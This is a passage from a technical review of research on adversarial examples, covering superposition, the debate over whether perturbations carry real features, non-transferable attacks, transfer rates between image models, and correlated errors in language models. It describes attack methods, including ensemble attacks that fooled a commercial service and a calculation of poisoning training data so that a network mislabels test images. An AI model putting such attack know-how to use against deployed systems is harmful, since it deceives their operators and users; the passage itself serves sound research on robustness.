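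The robust accuracies count against any claim that crowded class directions explain most of the brittleness. Widening the bottleneck from two dimensions to ten removed most of the overlap but raised robust accuracy by only about two points. Stevinson and colleagues take the uniformly low accuracies as evidence that vulnerability is not just a result of reduced capacity. However, the network also remains brittle when its class directions hardly overlap. Perturbations smaller than the 2/255 budget might reveal a larger difference.

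The same pattern appeared without a bottleneck. Stevinson and colleagues trained transformers with 384 dimensions before the class scores and increased the weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation in the activations fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Ordinary regularisation can thus crowd representations into a few dimensions even when a layer has many more. The experiment measured the structure of the attacks but not how easily they succeeded.

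Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. It cannot be necessary, because Goodfellow and colleagues' linear classifier was easy to fool and had no hidden layer in which features could be crowded. Whether superposition is sufficient depends on how the directions are arranged, since the three directions 120 degrees apart are in superposition and yet always give the right answer.

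### Neurons with one main job

Part of the original case for superposition was that single neurons often seemed to respond to unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Research from autumn 2026 disputes this evidence. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that most neurons in a related model have one function or one that dominates, though some have several. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examined what neurons add to a language model's output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or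 fewer of the sampled cases.

These findings don't show that class directions are free of overlap. Suppose a layer has one neuron for wheels, one for cargo beds and one for rear windows. If the "truck" direction gives equal weight to the wheel and cargo-bed neurons, and the "car" direction gives equal weight to the wheel and rear-window neurons, the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, even though each neuron represents only one feature. Predictions also typically depend on many neurons together. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that the largest Gemma 3 language model needs about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest to process each word or word fragment.

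Features can also be crowded outside the neurons, in a transformer's residual stream, the shared vector that each layer reads from and adds to. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in that vector but not in the neurons. Stevinson and colleagues designed their artificial bottleneck to imitate the residual stream, so their account could hold even if every neuron represented only one feature.

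Cammarata's findings are a more serious challenge to Gorton and Lewis, who apply superposition to hidden features throughout a network. Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the confusing neurons of InceptionV1, an older image classifier. After improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, whereas the toy networks pack unrelated concepts together. If the improved networks are as easy to fool as the original, neurons that mix unrelated concepts are not what makes them brittle.

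Another objection is that features may not be directions whose effects add up. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a single vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it was added to the model's activations. The readout formula may therefore be a poor guide to the middle of a network. The objection applies less to Stevinson and colleagues' class directions, because the final layer computes its scores by projecting onto those directions.

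### Fragile data and fragile storage

The superposition account is compatible with the view that models learn useful but fragile features, because superposition is a way a model stores what it learned, while fragile features are patterns in the data. Either can cause brittleness without the other. The classifier in the earlier example with measurements A and B is brittle although its internal representations are not crowded. In the artificial task of Stevinson and colleagues, the data contains no misleading patterns, and the network is brittle because it stores the classes in too few dimensions.

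In a real network, the two could interact. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that a feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on whether its stored direction overlaps with the directions that determine the network's answer. An attacker could then target even a large, visible feature through other features that share its space.

Gorton and Lewis use superposition to explain why networks trained on perturbed images with random labels can still classify ordinary photographs. They argue that the perturbations activate combinations of features that are useful in themselves. Elhage and colleagues' experiments with toy networks suggest how such combinations might carry information about the label. The networks tended to store two features in opposite directions if the features never occurred together. If image classifiers do the same, an attack that raises the score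 for "truck" would also suppress features that rarely appear with trucks, and a new network could learn to associate the absence of those features with the label "truck".

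## Whether adversarial perturbations carry real features of the data

Ilyas and colleagues claim that perturbations contain useful but fragile features. Their main evidence comes from the random-label and shifted-label training sets. New networks trained on these perturbed, mislabelled images classified ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs with 63.3% and 43.7% accuracy, respectively. In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper and a reply. Two of the comments offer other explanations of the result, and another describes attacks for which the result does not hold.

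### Leaked visible features

Even when the new labels are chosen at random, an attack may add faint traces of the new label's robust features. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much a classifier could learn from such traces. Goh took the ten features of a robust linear classifier, one for each CIFAR-10 class. Because the features are linear, Goh could calculate exactly how much damage an attacker can do to them, and so confirm that all ten survive $L_2$ perturbations of 0.25. Goh then trained another linear classifier on only these features of the altered images.

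Trained on the random-label set, this classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary test photographs, compared with 10% for guessing. Robust features had therefore leaked into the perturbations. A deep network trained on the same CIFAR-10 set reached 63.3%, so leakage explains at least 13.5 of the 53.3 points above guessing. It could explain more, since a deep network might use leaked features that a linear classifier cannot. Goh compares the 23.5% with 88%, but 88% is the result for Restricted ImageNet, and Goh used CIFAR-10.

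Goh's classifier scored only 6.8% on the shifted-label set. A score below chance makes sense because the visible content of each image consistently points to the wrong class. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had designed the shifted-label set to deal with this problem, and Goh agreed that fragile features plausibly account for most of the accuracy on it. The shifted-label experiment is better controlled, but its result is weaker and more variable. When Crawford and colleagues repeated both experiments, they got almost the same accuracy as the original with random labels (62.0%) but only 33.4% with shifted ones.

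### Learning from another network's mistakes

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrong labels on unperturbed images. Wallace trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, so it still misclassified 18,768 of the 50,000 training images. A new network trained on only those images, labeled with the first network's wrong predictions, reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set.

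Wallace describes this as a form of distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another from its outputs, and shows that it can work even on unrelated images. Wallace used a network trained on handwritten digits to label photographs of clothing, so a dress might be labeled an 8. A second network, trained only on the clothing and these labels, classified 91.0% of real digits correctly. On this reading, the altered training sets reveal what the first network had learned, and the perturbations are one of several ways to pass it on.

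Engstrom and colleagues accept much of this. The new network does learn the features the first one used, but these help it classify ordinary photographs only if they predict the photographs' labels. They add that a new network can also learn from the first one's mistakes. If the first network associates green backgrounds with frogs, it will label a horse in a field as a frog, and a network trained on that mistake can learn the same association. The shifted-label set prevents this because every horse gets the same new label whatever its background, so the new network can learn to recognise horses only from the perturbations.

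One of Wallace's examples limits what the method can prove. Wallace scattered 32 points at random in a square, labelled them at random, and trained a small network until it fitted all of them. A second network, trained only on adversarial examples of the first, gave 23 of the original points their original labels. Those labels followed no pattern, so perturbations can also pass an arbitrary fit from one network to another. Evidence for real features has to come from accuracy on new photographs, which an arbitrary fit would not improve.

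### Attacks built not to transfer

Nakkiran set out to construct perturbations that exploit only the quirks of one network. The method uses the attacked network $f$ and ten others, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$, with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. For an image with true label $y$ and target label $t$, it searches within the perturbation budget for an image $x'$ that minimises

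$$L(f(x'),\, t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i(x'),\, y).$$

The first term pushes the attacked network towards the wrong label, and the second keeps the other ten on the right one. Ordinary PGD uses only the first term. When it alters a picture of a dog so that the network labels it a plane, it may make the image bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. The second term discourages such changes, since they would also push the other networks towards the wrong label.

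Nakkiran tested the attacks on a new network outside the group of ten, then trained another on the perturbed images with shifted labels, as in Ilyas and colleagues' experiment.

| Attack | Success on the attacked network | Success on a fresh network | After training on the attacked images: true label | Shifted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
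| Nakkiran's, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, $L_2$ 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, $L_2$ 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's attacks succeed almost as often as PGD but rarely transfer, and a network trained on them learns the visible content rather than anything in the perturbation. These adversarial bugs exploit a flaw in one trained network rather than a predictive pattern in the data. Even a network trained on ordinary PGD examples at 8/255 followed the visible rule more often than the fragile features, whereas Ilyas and colleagues found the reverse with a smaller $L_2$ budget. Which of the two a network follows therefore depends on the attack and the training settings.

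This test may be flawed because the second term rewards strengthening the features of the true class, which could drown out features of the target class that are still present. Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment with random labels, so that strengthened features of the true class would no longer point consistently to one wrong label. The new network still reached only 11.3% accuracy, so the perturbations contained almost nothing for it to learn.

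Engstrom and colleagues accept that these attacks are bugs, which doesn't contradict their view that models would still be vulnerable without bugs. They also welcome the finding that a new network learns nothing from attacks that don't transfer between models, because they expect the attacks that transfer to be the ones that contain learnable features.

Nakkiran also objected to the definition of a non-robust feature, because any robust feature can be made to fit it by changing the feature's values only at points just outside the data. The altered feature predicts the label as well as before, but an attacker can reverse it by moving an image slightly off the data. Such features exist for every dataset, so their existence isn't evidence about photographs in particular. The shifted-label experiment is less vulnerable to this objection, since a new network would learn nothing about ordinary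 images from perturbations that only exploited the altered values.

The same experiment suggests a way to attack a network through its training data. If a network learns the true classes from images that are perturbed towards the next class and relabelled as that class, then training it on the same perturbed images with their correct labels should teach it to label each unperturbed image as the previous class. Using Ilyas and colleagues' figures, Nakkiran calculated that an attacker who could imperceptibly change every CIFAR-10 training image could make the resulting network mislabel 43.7% of test images this way, calling cats birds and dogs deer.

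### Other training methods

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argue that a real feature must do more than predict a label. If someone stamps an arbitrary mark on every training photograph of a cat, the mark predicts "cat" perfectly but gives no information about cats. They propose that a real feature should be useful under several training methods.

Li and colleagues compared ordinary training on labels with three methods that learn from images alone. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for two edited versions of the same image, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion trains it to remove noise. Each method learned from images that they had rebuilt to contain the features of either an adversarially trained network or a standard one. A linear classifier then used what the network had learned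 to predict the labels of ordinary test images. To make the methods comparable, they divided each method's accuracy by its accuracy after training on the original images.

In the worst of the four methods, robust features kept 79% of the original accuracy on CIFAR-10, while fragile features kept 31%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the figures were 67% and 13%. Attacks transferred well between models with different architectures when both were trained on labels, but poorly between models trained by different methods, even when the architecture was the same. Li and colleagues conclude that fragile features are shortcuts specific to a training method.

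A supporter of Ilyas and colleagues can answer that, under their definition, a feature only has to predict the label, and these patterns do. Li and colleagues also extracted the fragile features from networks trained on labels, and such features may be of little use to a network trained to fill in missing patches. But fragile features extracted from networks trained with the other three methods didn't carry over either. Although the findings don't give much reason to think the patterns are absent from the data, they are good evidence that the training objective determines which ones a network learns. This role for the training objective fits Engstrom and colleagues' own statement that the dataset is not the only cause.

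### Fragile parts of visible features

Fragile features could also be small parts of things that people see. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, contrast features such as the texture of a dog's nose with statistical artefacts that have nothing to do with a dog's appearance. A small perturbation can alter the texture, which might look meaningless on its own but belongs to a larger pattern that a person would recognise.

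To tell these possibilities apart, they trained one network on images with random labels and another on images with permuted labels, so that both had to rely on fragile features. They then tested both on photographs rebuilt to contain only the features that an adversarially trained network uses. If the fragile features were independent artefacts, the rebuilt photographs would not contain them, and the networks would have no learned features to classify with.

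On CIFAR-10, the network trained with random labels scored between 21% and 23%, depending on how robust the network used for rebuilding was. Leaked visible features could explain part of that score. They cannot explain why the network trained with permuted labels scored between 11.1% and 14.3%, because its visible features indicate the wrong class and should lower its score below 10%. Springer and colleagues treat this small margin above 10% as a lower bound on the contribution of fragile features entangled with visible ones. Their inference assumes that the rebuilding removed all independent artefacts, which nobody can check directly.

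If they are right, a network could be using pieces of the same evidence a person uses, each so small that an attacker can change it unnoticed. Describing the fragile patterns as alien to human vision would then be misleading.

### How common the bugs are

Nakkiran showed that bugs are available to an attacker who looks for them. Crawford and colleagues (2026) estimated how often an ordinary attack uses them. For each ResNet50 they attacked, they trained four more from different random starting weights and averaged the four networks' outputs into a single prediction $\tilde f$. They then calculated

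$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x),\, \tilde f(x')\big)}{\text{average } JS \text{ between clean images of the two classes}},$$

where $JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A value near 1 means that the perturbation changed the other networks' prediction as much as swapping the image for one of the target class would. A value near 0 means that the other networks hardly reacted, which Crawford and colleagues take as the sign of a bug.

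The table shows the share of successful attacks on a standard CIFAR-10 network that count as bugs under three cutoffs.

| | Budget 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs if the cutoff for $JS_\Delta$ is 0.01 | 23.1% | 14.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Bugs if it is 0.05 | 51.4% | 32.3% | 10.4% | 0.1% |
| Bugs if it is 0.10 | 64.3% | 39.6% | 14.5% | 0.2% |
| Robust accuracy of the network | 66.5% | 3.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |

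At a perturbation size of 1/255, about half of the successful attacks are bugs with a cutoff of 0.05, but the share ranges from a quarter to two thirds depending on the cutoff, which is fairly arbitrary. At 8/255, almost none are bugs under any cutoff. The share also fell on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, from 22.3% at 3/255 to 0.6% at 8/255 with the middle cutoff.

The share falls partly because many more attacks succeed. The attack changes the answer on roughly 28% of the test images at 1/255 and about 90% at 3/255, so the number of bugs roughly doubles between those budgets before falling sharply. The network still has bugs within 8/255, since Nakkiran's attack found one for nearly every image at that budget, but the table describes the perturbations PGD tends to use. Crawford and colleagues suggest that predictive features shape the loss most strongly, so an attack that follows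 the gradient finds them first once the budget is large enough.

Common image transformations also easily disrupt bugs. Crawford and colleagues took finished adversarial examples with a budget of 16/255 and applied the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes used in training. Ordinary PGD examples kept their target label 95% of the time, while examples built by Nakkiran's method kept it only 4% of the time and went back to the correct label 86% of the time.

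### Removing bugs without removing fragile features

The loss around a bug has a sharp minimum, meaning that it rises steeply when the image changes a little. Crawford and colleagues therefore tried sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that looks for weights $w$ whose loss stays low when the weights themselves change slightly:

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|v\| < \rho} L(w + v,\, x,\, y)\Big].$$

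SAM resembles adversarial training, except that it applies the disturbance $v$ to the weights instead of the image. In 2024 Yihao Zhang and colleagues found that SAM makes networks somewhat more robust to small perturbations without lowering clean accuracy, and suggested that it teaches them more robust features.

In Crawford and colleagues' experiment, SAM reduced the share of bugs at 1/255 from 51.4% to 9.2% and raised robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1%. To see whether the features had become more robust, they used gradients from the other four networks to measure the smallest perturbation that would change them. It averaged 0.013 of the pixel range (about 3/255) with both standard training and SAM, and 0.051 (about 13/255) with adversarial training. SAM thus seems to remove bugs without making the features more robust, which would explain why its benefit disappears at larger budgets.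 At 8/255, the SAM network's robust accuracy was 0.6%.

Adversarial training affects both kinds of attack. At the perturbation budget used in training (8/255), 26% of the successful attacks on the adversarially trained network were still bugs, but far fewer attacks succeeded.

### Why robustified images give so little protection

Crawford and colleagues replicated the robustified-set experiment. With standard training, a network trained on the rebuilt images had 42.2% robust accuracy at 3/255, compared with 3.7% for one trained on the original images. But at 8/255 its robust accuracy fell to 2.0%, while the adversarially trained network scored 61.6%. Li and colleagues had found a similar weakness and took it as evidence that some of the vulnerability lies in the model and not in the data. At an $L_2$ budget of 0.5, however, their network had 18.9% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, close to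 the 21.9% that Ilyas and colleagues had reported.

Crawford and colleagues found that only 6.4% of the successful attacks at 8/255 were bugs, which suggests that the gap at that budget is not mainly due to robustified images losing fragile features but keeping bugs. When they used the new network's features to rebuild the images a second time, the results looked like images rebuilt from a standard network. They explain this by the entanglement that Springer and colleagues described. If a robust feature consists of many fragile parts, images that contain the feature also contain the parts, and a network trained on those images in the standard way can rely on the parts.

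A dataset therefore doesn't determine which features a network will learn from it. This makes the robustified set weaker evidence that fragile features can be filtered out of data, although training on it does improve robustness at small perturbation budgets.

### What the transfer measure cannot show

Crawford and colleagues classify an attack as using features if it affects other networks. Feature-based attacks therefore transfer by definition, so the reported figures cannot be evidence that features cause transfer. The five networks also share an architecture, a training method and a dataset. If this architecture always develops a certain flaw, an attack exploiting it would affect all five networks and be classified as using features, even if the flaw were useless for predicting anything about photographs.

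The measure has some independent support from a test of learning rather than transfer. A new network can learn from training sets made with attacks that transfer, but not from those made with Nakkiran's attacks. But this compares two extremes, and most attacks may lie between them. Crawford and colleagues think bugs and features probably form a continuum, and they warn that the measure may fail where repeated training runs produce very different networks.

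The same caution applies to the result for SAM, because the comparison networks were also trained with SAM. If SAM merely made networks more alike, the share of bugs would fall. But greater similarity alone could not explain the higher robust accuracy at 1/255.

### Proofs that networks can learn from perturbations

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, explain mathematically how a perturbation can hold so much information. They study two-class networks with one hidden layer, trained for a very long time on images $x_1, \dots, x_N$ that are nearly at right angles to one another. An earlier theorem shows that such a network classifies an input $z$ by the sign of $\sum_n \lambda_n y_n\, (x_n \cdot z)$, where the $\lambda_n$ are positive weights. The best $L_2$ attack of size $\varepsilon$ towards a label $y'$ is then

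$$\delta = \varepsilon\, y'\, \frac{\sum_n \lambda_n y_n x_n}{\big\|\sum_n \lambda_n y_n x_n\big\|}.$$

Every perturbation is a weighted sum of all the training images, each multiplied by its label. It looks like noise because so many images overlap in it.

Suppose there are four training images of length 1, each along its own axis, with labels $+, +, -, -$ and equal weights. An attack towards the positive class adds $\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}(1, 1, -1, -1)$ to any image, and one towards the negative class subtracts it. Now give the four images the labels $+, -, +, -$, perturb each one accordingly with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and train a new network on the results. Up to scale, its decision rule is

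$$0.25\,(1, -1, 1, -1) + 0.05\,(1, 1, -1, -1).$$

The first part comes from the partly wrong labels and the second from the perturbations. For a new input $(1, 1, 0, 0)$, which resembles both positive images, the first part cancels out and the second gives the correct answer. For the second training image, the first part outweighs the second, so the answer is wrong. The general theorem has the same form. With random labels and enough examples, the new network agrees with the original except on inputs that closely resemble a few particular training images. Kumano and colleagues also proved that a network trained on pure noise with added perturbations can classify natural data it has never seen.

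A second paper, *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024), drops the assumption that the data are at right angles to one another, which photographs don't satisfy. It covers any data distribution, but requires a network so wide that its weights barely move during training. The width must grow at least with the square of the input dimension, although about 100 neurons were enough in experiments on Gaussian data. The two networks then agree on every input for which simplified versions of both give scores that are far enough from zero and have the same sign. Requiring the same sign assumes part of the agreement that the theorem is meant to explain, so the theorem doesn't guarantee how often the networks will agree on real images.

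Both proofs show that the new network recovers the old one's decisions, as Wallace's distillation interpretation predicts. The second proof applies even if the original labels are meaningless. Concluding that the recovered patterns are real features of the data also requires the original network to have been accurate on new images, as networks trained on ordinary photographs were.

### What the dispute has settled

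Both sides now accept that some adversarial examples are bugs and others exploit real features, so the two explanations are compatible. There is also good evidence that ordinary attacks at the usual perturbation sizes change patterns that help to predict labels. Leakage cannot explain the shifted-label result. Distillation explains how a new network acquires the patterns, but they are no less predictive under that explanation.

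Removing only the bugs or only the fragile associations would probably not make a standard network robust at 8/255. SAM removes most of the bugs, but the network still fails on nearly every image. Nakkiran's attacks succeed on nearly every image without using features that other networks share. Learning fragile associations therefore contributes to brittleness, but an attack can succeed without exploiting them.

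Researchers still disagree about whether the fragile patterns count as features of the data. The patterns predict labels on new photographs, which is enough by one definition, but they mostly don't qualify if a feature must be useful however a network learns. They are also entangled with visible features, so it is doubtful that anyone can separate them cleanly from the patterns that people use.

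## How often different models fail on the same inputs

Nakkiran's attacks almost never fool a second network, but ordinary attacks often do. How often depends on the pair of models, the size of the perturbation and what researchers count as a shared failure.

### Measures of shared failure

The transfer rate is the share of adversarial examples made on a source model that a target model also gets wrong. Including images that the target misclassified even before the attack inflates this rate, so careful studies use only images whose originals both models classify correctly. Studies also need to compare the rate with the effect of random noise of the same size, since a fragile target will get some noisy images wrong too.

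When an adversarial example transfers, the two models may give the same wrong label or different ones. A random choice among the wrong labels would match the source model's label 11% of the time with ten classes and 0.1% of the time with ImageNet's 1,000. Matching labels are better evidence of a shared weakness than a high transfer rate alone, because a perturbation that merely disrupted the target model would tend to produce a variety of wrong labels.

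For errors that involve no attacker, the natural comparison is with two models that err independently. Suppose each model classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right on about 810 images, both are wrong on 10, and only one is right on the other 180. They are right or wrong together on 82% of the images, purely because both are accurate. Robert Geirhos and colleagues proposed a measure called error consistency that corrects for this, which Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, write as

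$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = a_1 a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2).$$

Here $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the two accuracies, and $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of inputs on which the models are both right or both wrong. If the two models were both wrong on 60 images instead of 10, $c_{\text{obs}}$ would be 0.92 and $k$ would be $0.10/0.18$, or 0.56.

A high value of $k$ doesn't prove that the models share a flaw, because differences in difficulty between images can produce a high value on their own. Suppose 800 of the images are easy and neither model fails on them, while on the other 200 each model is right half the time, independently of the other. Each model still has an accuracy of 90%, but both are now wrong on about 50 of the same images, and $k$ is 0.44.

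### Transfer between small networks

Szegedy and colleagues made the first measurements on handwritten digits, using small fully connected networks. Examples made on a network with 200 neurons in each of its two hidden layers fooled a network with 100 per layer 20.3% of the time. The rate was 6.6% in the other direction.

Szegedy and colleagues also split the training images into two halves of 30,000. They trained two networks of different sizes on one half and a third network, with the same design as one of the first two, on the other half. The smallest perturbations that fooled the network they were made for, about 0.06 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, rarely fooled the other networks. When the researchers enlarged the same perturbations to 0.1, many more did.

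| Source and target | Transfer at about 0.06 | Transfer at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Same half of the data, different designs | 6.3% and 26.2% | 96% and 98% |
| Different halves, same design | 5.9% and 8.2% | 27% and 43% |
| Different halves, different designs | 5.1% and 8.2% | 22% and 50% |
| Random noise of the same size | 2.2–2.6% | 2.6–2.8% |

Each cell in the first three rows gives the rates in the two directions. At the larger size, networks with no training images in common shared failures at eight or more times the rate for noise. Networks trained on the same images shared nearly all their failures.

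### Transfer between large networks

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) repeated the measurement on ImageNet with five networks: three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They used 100 photographs that all five networks classified correctly. The perturbations had a root-mean-square size of about 23 on the 0–255 pixel scale, nearly three times the maximum that a budget of 8/255 allows.

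| Source | ResNet-152 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | – | 87% | 82% | 81% | 89% |
| ResNet-101 | 81% | – | 79% | 79% | 88% |
| ResNet-50 | 77% | 80% | – | 79% | 82% |
| VGG-16 | 78% | 83% | 83% | – | 95% |
| GoogLeNet | 61% | 62% | 66% | 81% | – |
| Random noise | 17% | 14% | 22% | 26% | 33% |

The columns are the target models. Adversarial examples fooled every target far more often than noise did, whichever model they were made on. A similar design doesn't guarantee more transfer, since examples made on VGG-16 fooled ResNet-50 slightly more often than examples made on the other two ResNets did. Transfer between two models can also be stronger in one direction. ResNet-152's examples fooled GoogLeNet 89% of the time, while GoogLeNet's fooled ResNet-152 only 61% of the time. Noise also disturbed GoogLeNet more than any other network,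 so a high transfer rate may partly reflect a fragile target.

As with the digits, the size of the perturbation matters a great deal. Perturbations of about 1.2 to 1.6 on the same scale still fooled the source network on every photograph, but they fooled the other networks at most 16% of the time, and in one case never.

Targeted attacks, by contrast, rarely transferred between models. They always produced the chosen label on the source model, but no other model gave that label for more than 4 of the 100 photographs. Larger perturbations did not help.

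To find the reason, Liu and colleagues mapped the models' decision boundaries around a photograph of an anemone fish. They recorded each model's label over a plane of altered versions, with VGG-16's gradient along one axis and a random direction along the other. The region in which the label stayed correct had nearly the same outline for all five models. A change large enough to make one model wrong therefore tended to make the others wrong too, and an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. Further from the photograph, the models' labels differed from one another. Each model gave at most 21 of the 1,000 possible labels across the plane, so almost any label chosen for a targeted attack was absent from it. The map covers only one plane around one photograph, but it is consistent with the transfer rates.

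An attack can be designed to exploit weaknesses that several models share. When Liu and colleagues optimised each perturbation against four of the networks together, using somewhat larger perturbations, the fifth gave the target label for 11–46% of the photographs. Untargeted examples made this way used smaller perturbations and fooled the fifth network at least 94% of the time.

They also sent targeted examples to Clarifai, a commercial image-recognition service whose model and training data they did not know. Clarifai gave labels unrelated to the true one for 57% of the examples made on VGG-16 alone, but labels close to the target for only 2%. For examples made on four networks, the figures were 76% and 18%. The researchers judged by eye whether labels were related, so these numbers are rough, but they show that a targeted attack can cause an error even when it misses the target label.

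### One perturbation for many images

All these attacks compute a new perturbation for each image. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) describes single perturbations that each work on most images. The method goes through a set of training photographs. Whenever the current perturbation doesn't change the network's answer for a photograph, the method adds the smallest extra change that moves that photograph across the decision boundary, then shrinks the total perturbation back to the allowed size.

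One such perturbation, made with a budget of 10/255 and 10,000 training photographs, changed the answer of the network it was made on for 78–94% of 50,000 new ImageNet photographs, depending on the network. On five other networks, it changed 39–74% of the answers. These are changes of label, whether or not the original label was right, so they aren't directly comparable with Liu and colleagues' transfer rates. Here perturbations did transfer more often between similar designs, at about 73% between VGG-16 and VGG-19 but only 39–40% from GoogLeNet to either of them.

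A single perturbation can work on so many images because the directions that most easily fool a network are similar from one image to the next. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the smallest perturbation that fooled a network for each of many photographs, and found that most of these perturbations lay close to a space of far fewer dimensions than the images have. A random vector from the 100 main directions of that space fooled the network on 38% of new photographs, compared with 10% for an ordinary random vector of the same length.

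Universal perturbations also push different images towards the same few labels. GoogLeNet assigned perturbed images from most classes to one of a handful of "dominant" labels, although the method didn't target any particular label.

### The same mistake or a different one

Liu and colleagues found that models often agree on the wrong label even when the attack doesn't target a specific label. Among untargeted examples made on VGG-16 that fooled both models in a pair, the two gave the same wrong label 13–40% of the time. Choosing at random among the 999 wrong labels would give 0.1% agreement, but that comparison overstates how surprising the agreement is, since any two models are more likely to confuse a terrier with another terrier than with an unrelated object.

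Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021), in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, studied whether models make the same mistakes, using three datasets with ten classes each. They counted only attacks that fooled the source model, on images that both models had classified correctly, and sorted the target model's answers into correct, the same mistake as the source and a different mistake. In most cases where the target was fooled, it made the same mistake. Pairs of models with higher transfer rates also made more of the same mistakes, with a correlation above 0.99.

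In one comparison on CIFAR-10, 4,586 targeted examples fooled a ResNet-18. A VGG-16 network classified 3,910 of them correctly, gave the same wrong label as the ResNet-18 for 426, and gave a different wrong label for 250. So only 15% of the examples transferred, but 63% of those caused the same mistake, compared with the 11% expected if the wrong label were chosen at random. When the attack also had to fool a third network, 35% transferred and 80% of those caused the same mistake.

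The same pattern appeared in photographs of aircraft sorted into 100 variants, such as the Boeing 737-700, where the chance rate was lower. When targeted examples made on a ResNet-18 fooled a VGG-16 network, the two models agreed on the wrong variant in 6–10% of cases, compared with about 1% by chance. When an untargeted one-step attack led the models to different wrong variants, both variants tended to come from the same manufacturer. For example, one model might predict one Boeing and the other model a different Boeing. Counting these mistakes as different understates how much the two models have in common.

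Even very similar models made different mistakes on the same inputs. Waseda and colleagues trained pairs of networks with the same design and starting weights, varying only random details such as the order of the training images. Under a one-step targeted attack on STL-10, a set of small photographs, about 20% of the adversarial examples led the two networks to different wrong labels. Some examples even led a network to a different wrong label than it had given at an earlier stage of its training. Larger perturbations more often led both networks to the same wrong label, but they didn't reduce the share of examples that led to different ones.

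They suspected that one perturbation can contain fragile features of two classes, which the two models weigh differently. To test this, they built perturbations that made one network predict one randomly chosen class and a second network predict another. This worked on over 90% of CIFAR-10 images. They then trained new networks on the perturbed images, using either the first network's wrong labels or the second's, as in Ilyas and colleagues' random-label experiment. When the original pair were ResNet-18s that had started from the same weights, the new networks classified 50–59% of ordinary photographs correctly with either set of labels, so the perturbations contained features of both classes. The results were less even when the original pair were a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16, where one new network scored only 10.2%, no better than guessing.

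Crawford and colleagues (2026) also found that larger perturbations are more widely shared. Successful attacks at 8/255 affected other networks far more consistently than those at 1/255. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) report that image perturbations made using public models also affect closed production models.

### Shared errors without an attacker

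Language models also make many of the same mistakes on ordinary questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one run by Hugging Face and the other, Helm, by Stanford. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option when both were wrong.

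| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | If wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than random choice would predict. A model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the differences between their ratings and human ratings were also strongly correlated across models.

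Kim and colleagues then estimated what makes two models agree when both are wrong. On Hugging Face, sharing a base architecture raised agreement by 7.6 percentage points, and coming from the same company raised it by 6.6. After allowing for these factors, agreement was also higher between more accurate models. It rose by about 5 points on Hugging Face and 13.5 on Helm if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average.

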